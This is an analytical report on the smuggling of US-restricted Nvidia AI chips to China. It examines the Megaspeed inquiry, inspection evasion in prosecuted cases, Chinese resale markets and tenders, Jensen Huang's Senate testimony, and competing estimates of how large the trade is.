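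Registering a company at an accountant's office is ordinary in Singapore, and a Singaporean can live in Shanghai. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington that works from public records, said only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. It also puts Megaspeed's Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, more than double the Speedmatrix figure, which covers one subsidiary and one year. It is also unclear where the money came from. A new company with a nearly empty office must have had a backer or large customer deposits, and bank records like those that exposed ALX would probably show which.

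#### The official inquiries

US officials rarely confirm an open investigation, but the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about the Megaspeed case on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

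The statement does not give the location or result of the June check. If it took place at the Singapore office, the agents may have seen only documents and desks, because most of the servers were in Malaysia.

The two departments also counted seventeen defendants in six other chip investigations. Those numbers match the ALX, Tampa, Houston, New York, Atlanta and Earthmade cases if Hao Global counts as a defendant, so there was probably no public Megaspeed charge. The count would not have included charges under seal.

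A week later Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Officials can list a company based on the risk of diversion, without the proof of past conduct that a criminal conviction would require.

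Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore's investigators had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The investigation of Megaspeed continues. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so Huang's release doesn't settle whether anyone broke them.

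Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export rules. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its accelerators. Because Megaspeed is paying the firm, a total alone would not answer Bloomberg's question about the gap, but published serial numbers and locations could if someone independent checked them against Nvidia's records.

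#### Smaller shipments with a recorded second leg

C4ADS did find trade records of chips travelling on to China, though in much smaller quantities. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia accelerators, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, almost exactly the price of one server with eight H100s.

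The records suggest that some exporters did not disguise their shipments, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. It would not have counted a shipment labelled "adapter module", as in Houston. But trade databases depend on customs forms, and a clerk can enter the wrong model. Prosecutors would also want the goods, evidence of payment or a witness.

### Data centres that existed for the inspection

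In the New York case, prosecutors say inspectors were shown dummy servers because the real ones had already left. Other reports describe a scheme in which a buyer installs real servers in Southeast Asia, lets inspectors see them, and only then dismantles the site and sends the accelerators to China.

The best-known version concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that, according to Tom's Hardware, has been accused of setting up "ghost" data centres in the region to pass audits and then shipping the chips onward. The article gives this one sentence, with no site, date, quantity or witness, so it is a lead rather than a documented scheme. The article also says US authorities uncovered several schemes, including some in which companies "physically removed accelerators from servers after inspection". It doesn't name a case, and the reported charges in the six American prosecutions don't include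 that allegation.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) told the Commerce Secretary in January that DeepSeek runs on Nvidia chips that are restricted from export to China. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how DeepSeek got the chips. Chinese companies could lawfully buy A100s until October 2022 and H800s until late 2023, and DeepSeek may do some of its computing outside China.

The method is physically plausible, and it would fool an inspector who switches the machines on, because they would work. It would also leave plenty of evidence. The electricity supplier would have a record of the day demand disappeared, and the shipment would involve crates, lorries and a flight or a ship. Someone who had seen any of this evidence could make the accusation much stronger.

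Later evidence gives more support to an older report on cheating during inspections. According to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, the technology news site The Information wrote that five people involved in smuggling said they had evaded recent checks by Supermicro. Some customers had allegedly copied the serial numbers of the servers they bought and attached them to other machines. Anonymous smugglers are poor witnesses because they may be boasting and nobody can check their claims. But the New York indictment later described people moving serial-number stickers in a warehouse, with video to support it. This makes the earlier accounts easier to believe, though it doesn't prove them.

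Nvidia responded that it insists on strict compliance from customers and partners, and that grey-market resales of used products burden its business rather than benefit it.

### The resale market in China

Once the chips are in China, sellers have much less reason to hide them. Chinese law allows people to receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips there, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The article draws on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The American offence is the earlier unlicensed export, which the final seller may have had no part in.

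The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the B200, which Nvidia could not legally sell in China, had become the most sought-after and most widely available chip on this market. Chinese distributors had begun offering it in May to companies that equip data centres. The newspaper identified one of the largest sellers as a company in Anhui province whose name means "Gate of the Era". The company was registered in February, on the same day as its parent in Shanghai, and sold ready-built racks of eight B200s. Posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, also claimed to offer banned processors, but the posts alone do not show that the sellers had them.

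Contracts and filings are better evidence than advertisements, but they document only the sale, not the route the chips took. The dates fit the New York scheme, which included B200s and allegedly sent its largest known batch to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Some of those machines could have gone to the sellers that the newspaper found. The only evidence of a link so far is the timing, and the sellers could have had other suppliers.

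Chips were already traded openly in 2024, when New York Times reporters found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* describes a trader who showed them evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to the mainland. That is as much as $51,000 a chip. The orders in the Atlanta case cost roughly $28,000 to $33,000 per accelerator, if each server held eight, so the Chinese buyer may have paid 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. The trader had an obvious motive to impress the reporters with a big deal, but the price is consistent with a shortage.

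Nvidia told the Financial Times that trying to build data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it provides service and support only for authorised products. In May 2026, it told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" as systems became larger and more complex.

This point is reasonable for a cluster of many thousands of accelerators, where parts fail every day and the software needs constant attention, but it is much weaker for a laboratory that wants one server. Even if smuggled chips are a bad purchase, people may still be buying them.

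### Tenders that name restricted chips

Chinese public bodies typically publish a tender inviting suppliers to bid, and later a notice naming the winner. These documents can describe the hardware in detail, and the buyer has no motive to invent them. But a tender proves only that a buyer wanted a chip. An award means that a supplier agreed to provide it, though the supplier may still fail to deliver.

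The largest collection of suspected schemes concerns the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. Many notices openly named Nvidia products, while others described systems containing American accelerators as "domestic". Military buyers also turned to shell companies and other intermediaries after the controls tightened.

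The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) adds that military units sought Nvidia chips in more than 500 instances between 2019 and 2025. In January 2024, for example, a Beijing division of the military's cybersecurity unit requested four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking tool. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military.

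That goes beyond the records, which document suppliers' agreements to deliver but no final deliveries. The records also show that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to relist some tenders for American hardware in another form after nobody completed them. Costello's more modest conclusion, that the controls slowed the military down and made it compromise, fits the evidence better.

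Rizzo called the idea that China's military relies on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly" and said the military had more than enough domestic ones. That may well be true, but a military with plenty of Huawei chips could still have bought some A100s through a shell company.

#### Universities and research institutes

Evidence from universities is sometimes stronger, because researchers often disclose their equipment. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, a December 2025 review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, found a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertised that the laboratory owned eight H200s. Scientists at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities wrote in a paper that they had used four H200s to train a model. At that point the United States had not licensed any H200s for China. The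 professor's claim is hard to explain unless someone, not necessarily the university, exported the chips illegally. The paper is weaker evidence, because the scientists could have rented the chips.

The review also includes a tender from the PLA Air Force Medical University for eight H200s, and one from a county-owned firm in Jiangsu for 48 servers containing 384 H200s. A project in Urumqi planned to use more than 8,000. That plan deserves more scepticism than an order for one server, because a developer can list chips to make a project look impressive before working out how to get them.

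C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a large mixed order, and regional resellers not authorised by Nvidia handled many of the sales. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives four examples of varying strength. A state telecoms institute awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Of the other two contracts, one was for networking and storage equipment and one was for a facial recognition server, and neither listed a restricted accelerator.

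The awarded A100 contract still doesn't prove a recent violation. The chip went on sale in 2020, so a reseller in 2025 might have had second-hand units that entered China legally. The same doubt applies to two purchases that Reuters found in 2026 and 3DTested summarises: a Supermicro system with eight A100s for the Harbin Institute of Technology and a workstation with four A100s for Beihang University. Both universities do defence research, and the restrictions on them may matter more than the age of the chips. An H200 is less likely to have entered China legally, because Nvidia released it after the controls began.

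The Wire China found that 23 Chinese companies Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions on the Entity List. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and a partner that sells many brands could have won a contract for other products, such as printers.

### Lawful access that resembles smuggling

In his opening remarks at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, chairman Tim Scott listed "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that he then complained about Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These practices differ in legal status, although a senator can reasonably object to all of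 them.

| Practice | Where the chips are | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sending servers from Southeast Asia to China without a licence | China | Illegal under US law |
| Reselling smuggled chips inside China | China | Chinese law allows the sale; the earlier unlicensed export broke US law |
| Renting computing time from a foreign data centre | Outside China | Often lawful; since November 2026 exporters need a licence for large arrangements they know about |
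| A Chinese-headquartered company buying chips for its own foreign data centre | Outside China | BIS says this has required a licence since November 2023 |
| Buying H200s under a US licence | China | Lawful |

Renting is the easiest arrangement to confuse with smuggling because the Chinese customer gets the benefit of the banned chip, but nobody has to falsify a shipping document. In December 2025, a school at Beihang University issued a tender for a supplier that could rent it H200-level computing power, and Reuters describes such rentals as increasingly common. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be running in Indonesia for customers in Shanghai, the smuggling theory would be wrong, though many of Megaspeed's critics would object just as strongly.

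According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Asia Times, Megaspeed's main supplier, Aivres, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and the servers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is an American company. Who owns the seller is a separate question from who owns the customer, and a foreign data centre that rents capacity to ByteDance differs from one that ByteDance owns.

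CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published in November 2026, found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. Delivering a server to them in California is not an export, though it might give China access to the technology. To show smuggling, the investigation would need evidence of a shipment abroad or of unlawful use from abroad.

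The rule on Chinese subsidiaries is more contested. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that US officials worried that subsidiaries outside China had legally bought servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The New York Times that the Trump administration had created the loophole when it rolled back its predecessor's global chip rules. However, BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 presented the licence requirement as dating from 2023.

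If BIS is right, many companies openly broke the law, whereas on McGuire's view they used a gap that officials had left open. BIS has so far avoided having to settle the question. The think tank FDD (2026) pointed out that the agency's guidance let companies that had bought controlled equipment without a licence keep running it until further notice. A prosecutor charging one of these buyers would have to explain why its conduct was criminal when the licensing agency was tolerating it.

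Licensed sales can also be confused with smuggling. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) cites a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that Nvidia, with Commerce's approval, sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. The same figure appears elsewhere as the number of Nvidia and AMD chips that Commerce approved, rather than the number delivered. Under either description the chips were licensed, so adding them to the smuggled total would overstate smuggling.

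### Nvidia's customer checks

Nvidia often sells through distributors and server makers, so it depends on them to know who the final user is. On 2 October 2026, the day after agents arrested Earthmade's owner, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling.

Megaspeed is the most obvious example of such a possible gap. Nvidia officials said the company had raised no red flags. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that it had raised many, including its ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies. Bartnick's view is more convincing, because a new company that has a Chinese predecessor and suddenly wants a billion dollars of chips in three months should prompt questions, even if all the answers turn out to be good.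 But Nvidia did ask some questions, and a compliance team can investigate a customer properly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

After the New York indictment, senators argued in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department that if Nvidia couldn't stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting chips, it could hardly police the use of chips it sold directly to China. The letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, also cites BIS's guidance against "self-blinding" and argues that Nvidia cannot outsource its due diligence. The comparison with direct sales is a little unfair, since the indictment says that Supermicro insiders deceived their own company, and Nvidia was one step further removed from the scheme.

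Nvidia sent out field inspectors, phoned customers to check whether they were genuine businesses, and drew up a new whitelist that cut the number of approved Asian clients by more than half, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. The companies that dropped off weren't all fronts, and some may have been too small to bother with the inspection. Being on a whitelist doesn't prove that a company is honest either, since Flying Tiger, the Taiwanese reseller, allegedly got onto an Nvidia whitelist.

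A June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes an allegation by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026. Culper is a short seller, a firm that profits when a company's share price falls, so it has a financial interest in readers believing this. Its figure also combines illegal diversion with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful, so it can't serve as an estimate of smuggling even if it is correct.

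The lack of charges may partly reflect decisions in Washington. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites insiders who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators reportedly took them to the FBI instead. The Commerce and Justice departments had claimed an "extremely strong track record" in their joint statement two weeks earlier. If the insiders are right, the lack of charges is weaker evidence of innocence than usual, but it still isn't evidence of guilt.

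### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

For a long time Nvidia said publicly that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. Warren's letter quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2025 the company told The New York Times that there was no evidence of anyone smuggling its chips into China. The Times article appeared in print on 10 October, the day Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Houston to smuggling Nvidia chips. His case was still under seal.

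Nvidia also didn't tell the newspaper that it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, which the government has since disclosed. It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but didn't explain why, and it stressed that its site visits had found no problems. The listing doesn't contradict the site visits, since a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution without having evidence against it. Still, Nvidia's statements would have misled a reader in October 2025 about how much it trusted Megaspeed.

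By May 2026 the emphasis had moved to how badly smuggled systems would work and how "rigorous and effective" enforcement was. On 3 December, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

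Huang's admission was a large change in position, but it added little evidence. He stated his belief about the trade in general, after two guilty pleas and several indictments had made the earlier position very hard to defend. The quoted admission doesn't name a customer or concede that Nvidia broke any rule, but it makes it harder for the company to dismiss the next report of diversion by saying that no diversion happens.

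Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors. Proving that would require showing what he knew when he said there was no evidence, and the records that Commerce requested in May 2025 might help. Much of the hearing concerned his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. The relationship could bear on how carefully Nvidia examined Megaspeed as a customer, but it isn't evidence of where any server went.

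Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter, and Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of its board members. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

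## Estimates of the whole trade and the cases that reach court

Researchers have used news reports, indictments and trade statistics to estimate how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. Their middle estimates are several times larger than the total in all the charged cases. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the trade, but the size of the gap also depends on the researchers' assumptions.

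### How researchers estimate the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published it, modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies re-export small batches from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies buy in bulk from server makers and send on part of what they receive. CNAS chose a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of these cloud companies or the size of their orders. A computer then drew values at random many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

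Many of the inputs come from press interviews in which smugglers described their own deals, so a few traders who boasted or made unusually large deals could distort the result. The paper also reports a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and two sellers can easily advertise the same chips.

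Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is more detailed and runs to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts calculate a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit calculations by the H100's. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as more than two.

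Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from a list of alleged diversions in indictments and press reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The New York case accounts for half of that and Megaspeed for another 39%. Epoch reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of all smuggling. It allowed for a detection rate between 10% and 80%, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%.

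The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, as a rough calculation shows. Using the middle of Epoch's ranges for the two big cases and its 80% figure for the accuracy of reports gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. Dividing by 80% instead gives 190,000, and dividing by 10% gives 1.5 million, a spread nearly as wide as Epoch's own range for this method. Epoch drew the 25% partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those detection rates may not carry over to chip smuggling, because tax authorities receive regular returns from most of the people they police, while server owners don't file yearly reports of where their servers are.

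For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each handles in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, but there was less reporting on 2025, so Epoch used a range of 20 to 200. This method gives a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but some of the same deals appear in both sets of evidence, and the second method draws heavily on the CNAS model.

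Epoch also compared its results with others by number of chips, whatever their power.

| Estimate | Year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The ChinaTalk figure comes from Aqib Zakaria, who projected the CNAS estimate forward by a year, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. Its range also looks overconfident, because it is much narrower than the CNAS range. Epoch dates the figure to April 2025 but may have meant 2026, because CNAS did not publish its report until June 2025.

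#### The gap in the customs records

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses a newer method, which compares two countries' records of the same trade and doesn't require a guess about detection. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling would explain the difference quite well. Chinese law allows people to receive the chips, so the importer can declare servers accurately, but the exporter in Malaysia has a reason to mislabel them. Two later seizures fit this pattern, because Malaysia would have recorded both shipments as exports of parts if nobody had inspected them. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers, worth about $13 million, declared as computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M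 AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, declared as electric components.

But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Customs offices usually record an import under the country where it was made and an export under the place it is going next, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could create the same gap. Many servers also contain no AI accelerators. If all $3.2 billion went to AI servers, it would buy about 51,000 accelerators at $500,000 per server, or 91,000 at the $281,000 per server in the Earthmade case. That is 11% to 20% of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips for all routes through 2025.

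#### What has changed since April 2026

*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports two developments that would move Epoch's figure in opposite directions. The first would lower it. Epoch's list includes roughly 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia now says it has visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the second-largest item on the list disappears, and the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, and two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited say they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

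The second, much larger claim comes from two anonymous people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, which would be half of Epoch's median estimate for the whole trade. Some of those chips may be the ones Megaspeed bought. No prosecutor has announced charges against Huang, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

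Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This may be a fair description relative to Nvidia's sales, since Epoch's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that amount is also about a third of China's.

### Adding up the charged cases

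Dennis's total of roughly $974 million combines $810 million of goods that allegedly went to China in the New York and Earthmade cases with the wire transfers in the Tampa case and a Houston figure that is mostly for goods that never arrived. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* uses broader figures, counting $2.5 billion for everything the buyer in the New York case bought and $170 million for the Atlanta order, which never shipped. The Houston case alone has three different amounts of around $50 million: the wire transfers from China, the chips that reached China, and the hardware and cash that the Department of Justice says the government seized.

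The table separates goods that prosecutors say reached China from goods that were ordered or shipped but did not arrive. Where a price or chip count is missing, the table uses assumed values of eight accelerators and $281,000 per server, or $500,000 for the Taiwanese B300 servers. The New York range uses both prices because some of those servers held B200s. The chip counts for ALX and for the Houston goods that arrived come from Epoch AI. The table prices the A100s in the Tampa case at $7,800 each, the value BIS put on similar chips in Virginia.

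| Case | Allegedly reached China | Chips | Did not reach China | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | $56 million | 1,600 | — | — |
| Tampa | $3 million | 400 | $5 million | 130 |
| Houston | $50 million | 1,776 | $110 million | 5,300 |
| New York | $510 million | 8,200 to 14,500 | — | — |
| Atlanta | — | — | $310 million | 8,800 |
| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,500 | — | — |
| Taiwan | $37 million | 592 | $28 million | 448 |
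| Total | about $960 million | 21,000 to 27,000 | about $450 million | about 14,700 |

The first total is close to Dennis's by coincidence. It excludes the Houston goods that never arrived but adds about the same amount from ALX and Taiwan.

The total for attempts is much less certain. English's second order in the Atlanta case may have replaced the first, which would mean counting the same customer twice. Much of the Houston figure is for chips that Hsu agreed to buy but never paid for. The table also leaves out other chips that agents seized in Houston, because some of them may have been Hsu's.

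The Singapore case fits neither category. At the Earthmade price, the $390 million in that case would buy about 11,000 accelerators, but the buyers are accused only of lying about who would use the servers. Epoch still counts about 15,600 chips from Singapore as diverted, before applying its general discount for false allegations and chips that never arrived.

The biggest uncertainty is how much of the $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case went to China. Prosecutors give a figure only for the spring 2025 batch, but Epoch quotes a passage saying that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction were diverted. Grunewald cites reporting that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. If all $2.5 billion went to China, the total that arrived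 there rises to between 53,000 and 84,000 chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments must have been counting roughly this way in November, when they referred to alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors".

#### The share of the trade

On the narrow count, the chips that allegedly reached China equal about 5% of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000. Across Epoch's full range of 211,000 to 1.09 million chips, the share is between 2% and 13%. Counting all of the New York sales raises the share to 11–18% of the median and 5–40% across the full range.

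Epoch based its estimate partly on these same cases and assumed that most smuggling goes undetected. The percentages therefore partly reflect that assumption and can't be used to measure how good the authorities are at catching smugglers.

The CNAS estimate is a better comparison in this respect, because CNAS published it before any of the American charges in the table. The $176 million that Earthmade allegedly received in the first ten months of 2024 would have bought about 5,000 accelerators, a little under 4% of the CNAS median for that year. Earthmade is also missing from Epoch's list, because prosecutors did not announce the case until October 2026. A $300 million scheme had therefore stayed out of public view for about two years, which supports Epoch's decision to allow for a lot of undetected smuggling but doesn't show how much there was.

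### Which schemes end up in court

In every American case, agents could reach a company in the United States, a US citizen or a founder of a Californian manufacturer. They can't easily get a Malaysian company's bank records or arrest its owner, even when American law applies to what the company did. Megaspeed shows how much slower an investigation can be when the company, its servers and most of its directors are abroad.

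Luck and the smugglers' carelessness also helped investigators. Agents found damaging messages on phones in the ALX and Atlanta cases, anonymous tips reached the authorities in Atlanta and Singapore, and a warehouse representative in the Houston case had noticed Nvidia's name on the goods. Smugglers who wrote less down, or whom nobody reported, are probably still operating. If so, the charged schemes are the clumsier ones, and court papers make the whole trade look more amateurish than it is.

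There is some evidence that large schemes have not reached court. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said that in mid-2024 journalists at The Information had interviewed people from eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Among the charged schemes, only Earthmade, the two Singaporean operations and perhaps the New York one could plausibly have been that large by then. Even if all four were among the eight, half of the networks would be uncharged.

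Court cases may overrepresent large schemes as well as careless ones. The New York case, the largest that prosecutors have brought, allegedly involved insiders, false leases and thousands of dummy servers, so carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why it reached court. The defendants allegedly texted about the audit and worked in front of a camera, but the scheme's size probably mattered more. A customer that buys $2.5 billion of servers attracts audits however careful it is, and a scheme that needs a hundred workers has a hundred possible witnesses. The schemes that never reach court could be mostly small and ordinary.

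Uncharged smugglers have also described simple methods to reporters. CNAS notes that most of the Chinese sellers in press interviews used overseas shell companies and tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Smugglers who talk to reporters may be less discreet than average, so the interviews are weak evidence about the most careful groups, but they suggest that many smugglers have avoided charges without being especially clever.

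Some of the missing cases may also not have been filed yet. If prosecutors take as long to bring charges as they did for Earthmade, they would file those over shipments from late 2025 near the end of 2027.

### How often anyone looks

Labeling a shipment of chips as "toys" works only if nobody opens the box. According to CNAS, BIS had about $55 million a year as of 2025 to enforce export controls on all products, not just chips. That budget had fallen in real terms even though the bureau took on the Russia controls and the chip rules in 2022. CNAS estimates that three smuggling deals reported in the press made about $140 million in profit, two and a half times BIS's annual enforcement budget. If each staff member costs $250,000 a year including travel and support, which is only a guess, $55 million would pay for 220 people worldwide.

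The White House asked Congress to raise the whole BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal year 2026. In late November 2026, Dennis still described BIS as running on "a fraction of the money" in the trade it polices.

Published accounts describe only one visit by a Commerce officer to the New York buyer and two checks on Megaspeed. Those two buyers accounted for about $7 billion of equipment and looked more suspicious than most. BIS may have made other inspections that nobody reported. But if these two got so little attention, a forwarder that received one shipment a month from ALX probably got none.

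The Departments of Commerce and Justice say monetary penalties across all export-control cases are eighteen times what they were under the Biden administration. One very large settlement could account for much of an increase like that, so the figure doesn't show that officials are checking more shipments.

CNAS recommends several ways to learn more without inspecting every warehouse. One is to pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with awards of 10% to 30%. This seems likely to work, since tips helped to expose the Atlanta and Singapore schemes even without a reward. It would work mainly against groups large enough to have a disgruntled member. CNAS also recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. BIS could require such proof for an export licence, to check on foreign buyers whose bank records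 and phones it cannot seize.
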